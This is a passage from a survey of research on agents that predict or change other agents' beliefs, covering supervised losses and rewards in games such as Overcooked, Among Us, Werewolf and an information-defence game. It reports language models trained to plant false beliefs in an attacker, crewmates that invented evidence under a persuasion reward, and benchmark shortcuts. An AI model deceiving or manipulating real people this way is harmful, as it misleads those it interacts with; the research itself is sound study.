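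The critic in belief shaping could make this easier. It takes others' estimated beliefs as input, so it can learn that a suspicious opponent is bad for the agent and an informed ally is good. Oguntola and colleagues do not mention giving their critic the second-order beliefs, but a designer could add these to its input without changing how the agents act after training.

All the experiments that use a neural network to predict other agents train it with a supervised loss. Jaques and colleagues train it to predict actions, *ELIGN* to predict observations, Aitchison and colleagues to predict beliefs, and Sane and colleagues to predict the observer's view. Unlike the published 2023 equations, none of these experiments relies on a reward to make the predictions accurate.

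Aitchison and colleagues have released their game and training program, which already calculates most of what a second test of the belief-prediction reward would need. During training, the program compares each agent's prediction of what others believe about its role with what they actually believe. Rewarding red players with the negative of this prediction error, instead of −log ρ, would test a reward for accuracy in a harder game than the one Oguntola and colleagues used. The two existing groups of runs, with and without the deception bonus, could serve as controls.

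## Experiments that train belief prediction by a supervised loss

Those experiments trained their predictors with a supervised loss, but most of the agents also received a bonus, or a correction to their policy, for their effect on others. Other researchers use the loss without these added incentives, an option Oguntola and colleagues rejected. This leaves only the prediction term of the gradient, so an agent has no direct incentive to go where others are easy to predict. Any improvement in its play has to come from what its network learns from the loss.

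The prediction in *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (2021) is the closest to a second-order belief. Each agent has private information, and a learned function estimates what its partner believes about that information. After every action, the function updates its estimate using the previous estimate, the action and the physical state. The estimate is an input to the network that values the agent's possible actions, so a second-order belief can affect what the agent does, which it cannot do in the published 2023 design. The agents take turns learning because a partner that learned at the same time would keep changing the beliefs the function has to predict. Ruhdorfer (2023), in *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, writes that the method outperforms other forms of self-play, but that its inventors were interested only in how agents perform with their training partners.

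### Predictions that the policy never uses

A loss can help even when the agent makes no use of its predictions. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent a memory network that combines its observations with messages from teammates into a hidden state. The policy chooses actions from this hidden state. A separate decoder uses the same hidden state to predict how every agent will move and how much reward each will collect. A central controller supplies the correct answers during training, and the loss is

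$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\left[\mu\,\text{MSE}(b_i^t, \bar b^t) + \nu\,\text{MSE}(p_i^t, \bar p^t)\right]$$

where b is agent i's prediction of motion, p is its prediction of rewards, and the bars mark the true values. The researchers discard the decoder after training. The predictions can therefore help only by improving the hidden state. They concern what other agents will do and earn, not what those agents believe.

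In one test, five predators that see only the squares next to them search a 12 by 12 map with ten obstacles for a stationary prey. The game ends when all five have reached the prey, or after 40 steps. In the other test, three footballers with limited sight attack against a defender and a goalkeeper.

| Extra losses | Predator and prey, average steps | Football, attacks that score |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and rewards | 22.21 | 83.64% |
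| Motion only | 24.52 | 72.97% |
| Rewards only | 36.86 | 19.14% |
| None | 39.37 | 8.35% |

These are the largest gains from a prediction loss in any of the studies, and the extra losses lengthened each training epoch by only about 8 per cent. But the predators trained without these losses averaged 39.37 steps, which means they nearly always ran out of time, so the comparison is with agents that had hardly learned the game. In the examples that Huang and colleagues show, the motion output also includes the prey's location, so some of the improvement may come from learning about the environment rather than about teammates.

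Agents that predicted more accurately also played better. The correlation with performance was 0.55 for reward predictions and 0.41 for motion predictions, yet removing the motion loss hurt performance far more than removing the reward loss. The researchers attribute this to the critic, which already learns to predict rewards, so a second reward predictor adds little. The same caution applies to rewarding belief prediction, because agents with accurate second-order beliefs may play well for other reasons.

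### Agents that fit only their own partners

All the agents in these teams share one network, so each works only with copies of itself. This is a serious limitation because agents trained together tend to settle on private conventions. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a signalling game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob either guesses the number, for a reward of 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or passes for 0. He then sees the true number, and the game continues for 16 rounds.

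Twenty-four codes pair each number with its own letter, and all work equally well. If Bob applies his own pair's code to a new Alice who uses a random one, he is right a quarter of the time and loses 0.5 per guess on average. He would do better to pass every time, and better still to work out her code from the numbers he sees. Bob never learns to do this in self-play, because the Alice he trains with has no reason to change her code.

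Ruhdorfer tested whether prediction losses help with this problem in *Overcooked*, a game where two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. The agents learned to predict the partner's next action, its next goal (the next game event it triggers, such as picking up a tomato) and the activations in its network. The game provides no true beliefs, so the labels came from recordings of each episode. The layer that produces the predictions also feeds the choice of action.

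The table gives average scores over 100 games in two kitchens. "Others" are the agents in the other three rows.

| Prediction losses | Asymmetric Advantages, with itself | With others | Many Orders, with itself | With others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 204 | 106 | 87 |
| Goal | 193 | 174 | 110 | 48 |
| Goal and action | 224 | 158 | 116 | 59 |
| Goal, action and activations | 308 | 177 | 130 | 75 |

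Every added loss improved self-play, but every version with a loss did worse with others than the version without one. The thesis reports no spread across training runs for these scores, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the pattern is the same in both kitchens.

In self-play on Asymmetric Advantages, the cook on the right learned only to put onions in pots, because its partner always delivered the soup. When it was paired with a scripted partner that also only placed onions, nobody delivered anything. Self-play agents scored between 0 and 5 in this situation, even those that had learned to predict their partner, because they had learned to predict one that always delivers.

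A belief-prediction reward would have the same weakness if agents trained only with each other. It might make the weakness worse, because it also encourages an agent to seek situations where it can predict its current partner's beliefs accurately.

### Training with many kinds of partner

The usual remedy is to train a population of varied partners first and then train the final agent with all of them. Ruhdorfer used two kinds of population. In one, the partners learn to choose different actions while still playing well. In the other, some partners have hidden preferences, such as preferring tomatoes to onions. The table gives the final agents' average scores with other agents. Where there are three scores, they are for training with the goal loss alone, with the goal and action losses, and with all three losses.

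| Training partners | Prediction losses | Asymmetric Advantages | Many Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied actions | No | 426 | 185 |
| Varied actions | Yes | 416, 422, 432 | 254, 182, 272 |
| Hidden preferences, published agent | No | 389 | 357 |
| Hidden preferences, retrained agent | No | – | 267 |
| Hidden preferences | Yes | 416, 438, 415 | 250, 283, 261 |

The consistent harm from self-play is gone, but the benefit depends on the kitchen and the population. The published agent, which another research group had trained with a different set of partners, far outscored the rest in Many Orders. When Ruhdorfer retrained it with the same partners as the agents with prediction losses, its score of 267 fell in the middle of theirs.

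The clearest gain was with scripted partners that never change their behaviour. Agents trained on varied actions averaged 205 without the losses and 307 with all three. Agents trained on hidden preferences scored about 310 with or without them. Most of the gain came from Many Orders, where the agent trained on varied actions without the losses scored about 30 with a partner that only placed tomatoes. The same agent scored 0 when paired with itself, so the losses may again have prevented a failed training run.

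There is some direct evidence that the losses changed what the agents represent. Ruhdorfer reduced each agent's memory to two numbers per game and trained a simple classifier to identify which of three types of partner the agent was playing with from those numbers. The classifier was right 68 per cent of the time for agents with prediction losses and 54 per cent for agents without them, compared with 36 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy for individual agents with the losses ranged from 50 to 92 per cent.

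Ni and colleagues use predictions more directly, to choose which of several policies should act. Stepputtis and Sycara, who also worked on the 2023 proposal, are among the researchers. Their starting point is that a single agent trained with many partners often settles on a compromise that suits nobody especially well. They therefore sort the partners into groups and train a specialist for each group. Two pairs of agents, A and B, count as similar if they can swap members without losing much:

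$$\text{similarity} = \frac{R_{AB} + R_{BA}}{R_{AA} + R_{BB}}$$

Here R_AB is the average return when the first member of pair A plays with the second member of pair B, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If the original pairs score 200 and 180 and the mixed pairs score 50 and 45, the similarity is 95/380, or 0.25.

Prediction networks then learn to infer a partner's intention from what the agent has observed. The label is the next high-level action in the recording, such as dropping an onion into a particular pot. One network learns from each group of partners, and a global network learns from all of them. When the agent meets a new partner, it calculates for each group i

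$$D_i = \sum_{t}\sum_{m} D_{KL}\left(c_t^{i}[m]\,\|\,c_t^{\text{global}}[m]\right)$$

where c[m] is the predicted probability that the partner intends action m. The specialist for the group with the smallest D takes over. The agent repeats the calculation at every step, so it can change its mind about the partner during a game.

The researchers compared this system with a single agent trained with the same partners in seven *Overcooked* kitchens. The system did at least as well in six of them when the agents saw everything, and in all seven when they did not. In the hardest kitchen, its lead grew with the number of training partners. Scores fell when the researchers removed either the grouping or the selection by predicted intention. However, the system also trains several policies, while the single agent has only one, so prediction does not account for the whole gain. Replacing the list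 of 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions made little difference. The predictions may help mainly by distinguishing kinds of partner, which does not require a detailed account of the partner's mind.

### How much accurate knowledge of others is worth

Another way to judge a prediction loss is to ask how well agents would play with perfect predictions. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces a game that allows this comparison. Three or four agents on a grid start with different pieces of information and try to collect them all. They also benefit from telling others something new. Each agent sees the whole grid but hears only its immediate neighbours. An agent that has every piece can collect a large reward at its base, after which it forgets what it learned from others.

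To play well, an agent has to keep track of who knows what. The researchers gave some agents a table of this information, which feeds into the policy. Simple rules fill in most of the table. An agent that speaks knows that everyone within earshot heard, and an agent that hears somebody speak knows who else was close enough to hear. The hard cases are conversations that the agent sees but cannot hear. One version assumes that nothing was said, another assumes that the speaker chose the piece of information that the fewest listeners knew, and a third uses a neural network to estimate what was said. An "oracle" agent receives the true table instead.

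| Agents | Reward per agent, averaged over 12 versions of the game |
|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 |
| General-purpose memory | 24.4 |
| Table, with a neural network for unheard talk | 23.2 |
| Table, assuming that nothing was said | 31.7 |
| Table, assuming the most useful piece was said | 32.7 |
| True table | 44.8 |
| Hand-written routine | 64.0 |

The oracle outscored the best of the other learned agents in 11 of the 12 versions, so accurate knowledge of others was clearly valuable, and the other learned agents were well short of it. The neural estimate did worst of the three tables. Sclar and colleagues describe no supervised loss for it, so the network had to learn what others know from the task reward. The simulator records the true table, so a designer could easily add a supervised loss, a reward for accuracy, or both.

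Agents following the hand-written routine meet in the middle of the grid, take turns sharing what they know, and leave once they have everything. They never estimate what other agents know, yet on average they comfortably beat the oracle agents. This means the oracle agents hadn't learned to use their information well, and better belief prediction wouldn't fix that. The routine also works only because all its agents follow it, so it is another shared convention.

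### When modelling arises without a prediction target

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used no prediction loss. They trained agents with an ordinary memory network to play *Overcooked* for the task reward alone. The partners differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and how quickly they served soup. The agent could not observe these speeds directly, but an extra action let it decide which job its partner should do.

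After training, the researchers tried to read the partner's two speeds from the agent's memory with a linear probe, a very simple classifier. At the start of an episode the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers, but it improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. It was most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs, less accurate for agents that had trained with a single partner, and least accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners but could not assign the jobs. Meeting many partners was evidently not enough by itself, and the agents stored much more about a partner's speed when they had to make a decision that depended on it.

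The agents also acted on this information. They tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster. When the researchers replaced a partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, soup production dropped and then recovered as the agent reassigned the work. In another experiment, "blind" agents saw only their own square and what they were holding, while their partners varied in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. These scores suggest that the blind agents adapted to their partners, but don't show what the agents remembered about them.

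A partner's speed is a fixed trait and involves no false belief, so this result does not show that second-order beliefs would emerge in the same way. It does weaken the case for always training them explicitly. An agent may learn to model something about its partner without a supervised loss if the best action depends on it and the task reward makes that dependence easy to discover. If the best action doesn't depend on it, a loss will fill the agent's memory with information it doesn't need. A loss should help most when the information matters but the task reward is too rare or too indirect to teach it, as in the football game, where the attackers get no reward until they score.

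### Better representations or better situations

Training agents to predict beliefs with a supervised loss seems to help largely by improving their internal representations. The strongest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, whose policy never receives the predictions and can benefit only through the shared hidden state. Their agents were not rewarded for finding situations in which teammates were easy to predict. A better representation can still change where an agent goes, since a predator with a good idea of where its teammates are heading can search elsewhere. They did not measure how much of the improvement came from such changes in behaviour.

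None of these studies rewards agents for accurate predictions, so none compares the loss with such a reward in the same multi-agent task. The closest evidence comes from experiments described earlier. Satsangi and colleagues found that adding a reward to a loss helped a single agent choose cameras, but that agent's only task was prediction. Jaques and colleagues found that agents with a loss and a social bonus outperformed agents with the loss alone, but the bonus rewarded influence rather than accurate prediction. A designer who wants agents to predict one another therefore has better reason to start with a loss. An experiment to find out whether a reward adds anything would need to give the control agents the same predictor and loss, and test both groups with unfamiliar partners as well as the ones they trained with.

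A reward helps most when an agent must take extra actions to get evidence about another agent, as in the earlier window example. In the kitchen environment used by Mon-Williams and colleagues, a partner's speed becomes apparent during normal cooking, so a reward for seeking it out would probably add little.

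## Language-model agents rewarded for reading and changing beliefs

The predictors in the earlier experiments are networks that output numbers. An agent built on a large language model can instead write its prediction in words, for example that another player thinks the door is unlocked. The model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, and reinforcement learning treats each drawn token as an action. A reward for accuracy therefore trains the predictor directly, unlike the reward in the published 2023 design.

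### Why a written prediction learns from reward

Suppose an agent observes x, writes a prediction y and then takes an action a. The log-probability of what it did has two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y)$$

The behaviour term of the gradient multiplies the gradient of this sum by the reward. The first part of the sum makes highly rewarded predictions more probable, and the second does the same for actions. Oguntola and colleagues' agents compute their second-order beliefs without sampling them, so PPO has no log-probability for the prediction and only the part for actions remains. A language model's action also depends on the text it has just written, including the prediction, so a better prediction can lead to a better action.

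A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight guesses about another player's belief are right, and a right guess earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right guesses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, whereas a supervised loss would still provide the right answer.

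A right-or-wrong reward also trains B to report A's most likely belief, whereas squared error trains it to report a probability. If A believes the door is locked in 60 per cent of the situations that look the same to B, the first trains B to always write "locked" and the second trains it to output 0.6.

### Rewarding correct answers about nested beliefs

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised and reinforcement training on questions about short stories. In one story from the HiToM question set, five people enter a cellar, one of them moves some corn, and they leave one after another. The model has to identify where Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is, which is one level deeper than the 2023 agents' predictions.

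The researchers trained each model in four ways:

- In the first supervised variant, the model learns to output only the correct answer.
- In the second, it learns to reproduce a rule written by a larger model, followed by the answer. A typical rule says that if Noor believes the jug holds oat milk, she will use it for the latte.
- In the first reinforcement variant, the model reasons freely before it answers.
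- In the second, it writes its own if-then rule before it answers.

In both reinforcement variants, the model receives a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, with 0.5 added or subtracted depending on the format. The table gives one model's percentage of correct answers on HiToM and the average percentage for five Qwen2.5 models on four question sets.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, HiToM | Qwen2.5 average |
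|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 45.5 |
| Supervised, rule and answer | 41.1 | 61.4 |
| Supervised, answer only | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| Reinforcement, free reasoning | 58.9 | 67.0 |
| Reinforcement, rule | 65.6 | 74.2 |

Reinforcement clearly scored higher than supervised training on the answers in the Llama models, but in the Qwen models free reasoning was no better on average than supervised training. The advantage of rules over free reasoning is also less certain than it looks, because the models that wrote rules began with a short supervised warm-up on about 100 examples from each question set. Without it, the rule variant's average lead in the Qwen models shrank to 0.84 points.

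All four variants learn from the same correct answers. Reinforcement learning lets a model try different reasoning and keep whatever leads to the right answer, while the supervised variants either omit the reasoning or copy another model's. A predictor like the one in the 2023 method writes no intermediate text, so this comparison gives no reason to train it with a reward rather than a loss.

The reward also does not check the reasoning. One of the smallest models answered a question about Noah correctly after writing the rule "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket." *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes an additional reward for naming whose mind the question is about, because models often confuse the person who holds a belief with the person it concerns. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that what small models learn from such training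 does not generalise.

These scores measure how well the agents answer questions, not how well they play. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) treats reporting an opponent's belief and playing well against that opponent as separate abilities.

### Rewarding a correct guess about an opponent

*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) rewarded predictions inside a game, which makes it the closest language-model counterpart to the 2023 experiment. An attacker tries to learn which department and team Diana works in at a company, and may already know part of the answer, such as her division. The defender knows everything about Diana but not how much of it the attacker knows, and tries to make the attacker leave with a false answer. Both know the company's structure, so if the defender names a department outside the division the attacker already knows, the attacker notices the lie and loses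 trust in the defender.

The defender writes down what it thinks the attacker knows before each reply. The researchers trained it with two rewards, separately and together:

- The fooling reward is 1 if the attacker announces success with a false answer and has learned nothing new that is true. This is both the task reward and a reward for changing a belief.
- The prediction reward is 1 if the defender correctly identifies what the attacker knew at the start. A language model acts as judge.

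The defender was Qwen3-14B and the attacker was Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives percentages for 75 test scenarios, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows how often the defender was right about the attacker's current beliefs, including false ones the defender had planted.

| Reward | Fooled, attacker with prior knowledge | Fooled, all attackers | Prior knowledge identified | Current beliefs identified |
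|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 13.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 49.3 |
| Fooling | 34.4 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 62.4 |
| Prediction | 40.6 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 65.5 |
| Both | 42.4 | 51.3 | 58.7 | 64.9 |

The prediction reward alone tripled the defender's success against attackers with prior knowledge. It also improved the tracking of false beliefs, even though it only rewarded predictions of the attacker's initial knowledge, which was incomplete but never false. Trained defenders asked more diagnostic questions. Oguntola and colleagues had hoped for this kind of behaviour, in which an agent acts to find out what another believes. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, showed the same pattern. Its success against attackers with prior knowledge rose from 11.5 per cent to 57.3 per cent with the fooling reward and to 62.5 per cent with the prediction reward.

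A separate test supports the explanation that it helps the defender to know what the attacker knows. When the researchers gave the untrained Qwen defender this information, its success rate against the same kind of attacker rose from 16.7 to 59.4 per cent.

The result may not apply to the 2023 method. The defender is instructed to use its estimate to mislead the attacker, so it can make use of a good prediction even without a fooling reward. An agent that learns from scratch has no such instructions. The instructions also contained strategic hints, and without them the prediction reward raised the share of correctly identified prior knowledge only from 26.0 to 29.3 per cent. The fooling reward raised it to 39.3 per cent and also produced more fooling, 42.7 per cent against 34.7.

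The third reason is that the advantage of the prediction reward depended on the opponent. Xiao and colleagues tested the defenders against three kinds of attacker they had not trained with, including one that bluffs about what it knows. Against attackers with prior knowledge, defenders trained only to fool the attacker succeeded in 39.9 per cent of conversations on average, compared with 34.7 per cent for defenders trained only for prediction and 35.4 per cent for defenders trained for both. All did much better than the untrained defender, which succeeded in 17.4 per cent. Against the attacker used in training, adding the prediction reward to the fooling reward raised overall success by 4.7 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.3.

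The experiment also has no group trained to predict with a supervised loss. The supervised control imitated conversations in which the defender had fooled the attacker, and it did no better than the untrained model. Since the program knows what the attacker initially knows, another group could be trained directly to match its written estimate to that knowledge. Comparing this group with the others would separate the benefit of predicting better from the benefit of learning to ask questions.

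### Listening through a loss, speaking for a reward

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) combined a supervised loss with a reward for persuasion, which depends on whether listeners change their minds. The agents play a text version of Among Us, in which four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. Whoever finds a body can call a discussion, after which the players vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the impostor.

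Before the discussion and after every message, the program queries each living crewmate about whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. The listening loss is the cross-entropy −log π(q | τ), where q is a vote for the true impostor and τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. Like the belief loss of the 2023 method, it trains a first-order belief on the truth, but here the belief is the probability of a vote, so it necessarily influences play.

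The speaking reward adds up the same probabilities over the set C of living crewmates and pays the speaker for the change since the previous survey, at time t′:

$$B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k), \qquad r_t = B_t - B_{t'}$$

If three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to the true impostor, and a message raises these to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the speaker receives a reward of 0.5, the total increase. The impostor's reward has the opposite sign, much as red's does under Bayesian belief manipulation. The program reads the listeners' beliefs and rewards only changes in them, so no agent has to predict what another believes.

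The untrained language model, with 1.5 billion weights, won fewer than 20 per cent of games, as did one with 7 billion. Crewmates trained by reinforcement learning on the game's own reward did much better, but they were poor at identifying the impostor. Even a model that started with good listening skills lost them during this training and ended up voting for everyone with equal probability. Crewmates can lose after a correct vote or win after a wrong one, so the game's reward is a poor measure of the quality of a single vote.

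Adding the listening loss produced a large further gain. Crewmates trained with the full method, which also includes the speaking reward, won twice as often as those trained on the game's reward alone. Sarkar and colleagues describe the speaking reward's contribution as relatively small. Crewmates trained only to listen already told others whom they suspected. When the impostors also learned over several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent, depending on the training run.

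The speaking reward goes to any message that moves listeners towards the truth, even a false one. Crewmates sometimes invented evidence to get the impostor ejected. When all the crewmates learned together, they also developed private conventions. In some runs they stayed silent and voted out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that a convention could not spread to the whole team.

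### Rewards for reading, for influence and for winning

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) replaced the listening loss with a reward. They first trained agents in six games of hidden roles or hidden information, using a reward that depended only on whether the agent's side won. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, where villagers try to find and vote out hidden werewolves, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38.

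In Avalon, only the Assassin role improved steadily. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying an opponent called Merlin, and its reward depends mostly on that inference. This agrees with the kitchen experiments of Mon-Williams and colleagues, in which agents learned to model a partner when an important decision depended on doing so.

The researchers then defined two separate rewards, each averaged over the relevant set E of moments in a game:

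$$R_{\text{read}} = \frac{1}{|E_{\text{read}}|}\sum m_{\text{read}}(b, z), \qquad R_{\text{inf}} = \frac{1}{|E_{\text{inf}}|}\sum m_{\text{inf}}(u, A, z)$$

For reading, b is the belief the agent writes down and z is the hidden truth. If the werewolves are Ann and Bob and the agent names Ann and Cleo, half of its names are right and it has found half of the werewolves, so it scores 0.5. For influence, u is the effect the agent intends, such as getting a suspect voted out, and A is what the other players then do. The researchers call inferring a role from a discussion "social reading", but the resulting belief is a first-order belief about a fact of the game. An agent that knows exactly who the werewolves are may not know whom the other villagers suspect.

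Training only on reading beliefs raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in identifying the teams in Avalon from about 55 to 78 per cent. Influencing other players was harder to learn. In a one-night version of Werewolf, the agent played a helper of the werewolf and tried to direct votes towards an innocent player it chose. Training raised its success rate by 28.7 percentage points with DeepSeek-7B and 11.8 with Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2 to 6 points with three other models. The werewolf team's win rate rose by 48.0 points with DeepSeek-7B, 16.5 with Qwen2.5-7B and 4 to 6 with the others, so persuasion affected the outcome when the model learned it well.

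A test in Avalon measured influence more carefully by having the other players vote on a proposed team twice, first without the agent's message and then after reading it. Training increased the frequency of the intended result by 11 to 21 points, depending on the model.

The combined training uses the reward

$$R = \lambda_{\text{read}}R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_{\text{inf}}R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_{\text{aux}}R_{\text{aux}} - \lambda_{\text{fmt}}P_{\text{fmt}} - \lambda_{\text{leak}}P_{\text{leak}}$$

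where the two penalties are for invalid output and for revealing secret information. One policy controls every player on a side. Its win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 in Werewolf with six players, from 10 to at least 95 with nine, and from near zero to between 65 and 75 in Avalon. The nine-player policy then faced nine different language models as werewolves, in 100 games each, and won between 72 per cent (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96 per cent (against Qwen3-4B).

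Zhang and colleagues emphasise that winning was not part of this reward. But the auxiliary term R_aux gives credit for events such as voting out an adversary, which is how the villagers win, so the combined reward is closer to a task reward than its two main parts alone would be. To separate reading others' beliefs from influencing them, they changed only the instructions and did no training. The table gives the villagers' win rates in Werewolf when the instructions asked them to write down beliefs about roles, to plan how to affect others, or both.

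| Model | Neither | Reading | Influence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Reading beliefs helped every model at least a little, but planning influence alone nearly halved Qwen3-4B's win rate. A villager who persuades others without knowing whom to suspect can get the wrong player ejected. It is unknown whether the two rewards would contribute in the same proportions during training.

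Blind ratings of whole games also favoured the trained policy, which scored 2.5 out of 5 against 1.4 for the original. The researchers describe the raters as people, but they also repeat the analysis without an opponent that overlapped with "the evaluator model family", so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings.

### Modelling a partner without any reward

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, trained a language model to predict its partner with a supervised loss and nothing else. Two copies of Qwen3-8B play together, and the partner writes out its reasoning before it acts. The program divides this text into eight parts and takes the network's internal activations at the middle of each, and at the start and end of the whole text. The main agent can't see the text. It has to produce ten matching vectors, ẑ, from its own view of the game, and the loss measures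 how far their directions differ from those of the partner's vectors, z:

$$L_{\text{ToM}} = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\cos(\hat z_k, z_k)$$

The loss is zero if all ten vectors point in the same direction as the partner's. After training, the agent first produces its ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them as extra input. The prediction can therefore influence what the agent does, unlike f in the 2023 method. The agent is trained to predict the partner's whole line of thought, which may include beliefs, plans and much else.

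The table compares the method with the untrained model and with the best of the other methods, most of which only change how the model reasons during play. In Decrypto, one player decodes a teammate's clues while an interceptor tries to do the same. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

| Task | Untrained | Best other method | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
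| *Overcooked*, average score | 94.7 | 98.9 | 106.7 |
| Negotiation, deals reached | 62% | 68% | 71% |
| Decrypto, wins as decoder | 10.4% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, wins as interceptor | 87.4% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Hanabi, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Capturing an adversary together | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Escaping an adversary together | 75% | 92% | 92% |

The evidence is strongest in *Overcooked*, where 16 of 18 comparisons with other methods were statistically significant. None of the differences in negotiated deals were significant, and the capture and escape results come from only 6 and 12 games, respectively. An *Overcooked* agent given its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so the learned vectors achieved about half the improvement that this information produced.

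A control model that learned to summarize its partner's reasoning in text averaged only 97.6. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that a sentence commits the agent to one account of its partner, while vectors can represent several possibilities at once. Written predictions are easy to reward, but they may represent uncertain beliefs poorly.

The researchers also asked the agents what their partner believed they were trying to do. Accuracy rose from 42 to 52 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. In a false-belief test with ingredients hidden in cupboards, accuracy rose from 74 to 88 per cent. The untrained model also reached 88 per cent when it reasoned three times and took the majority answer, so this result is not strong evidence that the vectors represent false beliefs in particular.

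Although the agent trained only with a copy of itself, it also played better with unfamiliar partners. Its average *Overcooked* score rose by 17 points with GPT-5.4 and by about 8 with a weaker Gemma model. Ruhdorfer's agents, which learned the same game from scratch, did worse with unfamiliar partners when they trained with prediction losses in self-play. A pretrained language model has already learned many ways of playing, which may make it less likely to adopt the habits of a single partner.

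## Measuring whether agents predict beliefs and act on them

The language-model agents of Sivakumaran and colleagues scored higher in *Overcooked* and answered more questions about their partner's beliefs correctly. That does not prove that they cooked better because they understood their partner better, since an agent can win a game without predicting anybody's beliefs or predict them accurately without using the predictions. Oguntola and colleagues published the rewards from their deception game but no accuracy figures for the second-order beliefs, so we can't tell whether their agents predicted those beliefs accurately or used the predictions.

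### Winning by a shortcut

In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that success at a task is weak evidence of theory of mind, because agents learn whatever earns the reward. Their main example is an experiment that three of the four researchers had helped run, in which a subordinate agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent could not see it. The subordinate could do just as well without taking the dominant agent's perspective, by using a geometric rule that combines the dominant agent's position and orientation with the position of the food.

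Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts in other tasks too. When three agents learn to cover three landmarks, each may seem to infer where the others are heading, although the starting positions alone could determine who goes where. The same shortcut might work in the physical deception game, where the good agents also have to divide landmarks between them. Aru and colleagues don't claim that agents actually used these shortcuts. They doubt that harder games will solve the problem, since even the card game Hanabi has statistical regularities that an agent could exploit.

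A belief-prediction reward helps a little because it rewards the prediction directly, but agents can also use shortcuts to predict beliefs. If agents near a door nearly always know that it is locked, B can predict A's belief from A's distance to the door. B will then be wrong when a new wall blocks A's view. An experimenter can test for this by changing only the wall and keeping every agent's position and orientation the same.

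Language models do learn such shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports finding simple rules that answer the questions in four of eight popular theory-of-mind question sets. One rule answers 95 per cent of HiToM questions correctly, far more than the Llama model that Oh and colleagues trained did. The rule is to name the place where the object was when the first person mentioned in the chain of beliefs left the scene.

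The same researchers trained a small model on another of the flawed sets. Its score on that set rose from 49.5 per cent to between 93 and 96, while its score on HiToM fell from 38.5 to between 31 and 33. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning had this result. HiToM also has a shortcut, so it is an imperfect test of reasoning, but the improvement clearly did not carry over to it.

### Accuracy when false beliefs are rare

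An accuracy figure can mislead even without a shortcut. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who choose among 24 places to study, eat, exercise and so on. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. A network observes a pedestrian's past and current walks and predicts the pedestrian's preferences, beliefs about each place and destination.

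About 13 to 16 per cent of the belief entries are "closed", and each of these is a false belief. A program that always answered "open" would be right about 86 per cent of the time but would never detect a false belief. The trained network was right on 76.1 per cent of entries in validation, so it looks worse than that program if accuracy is the only measure.

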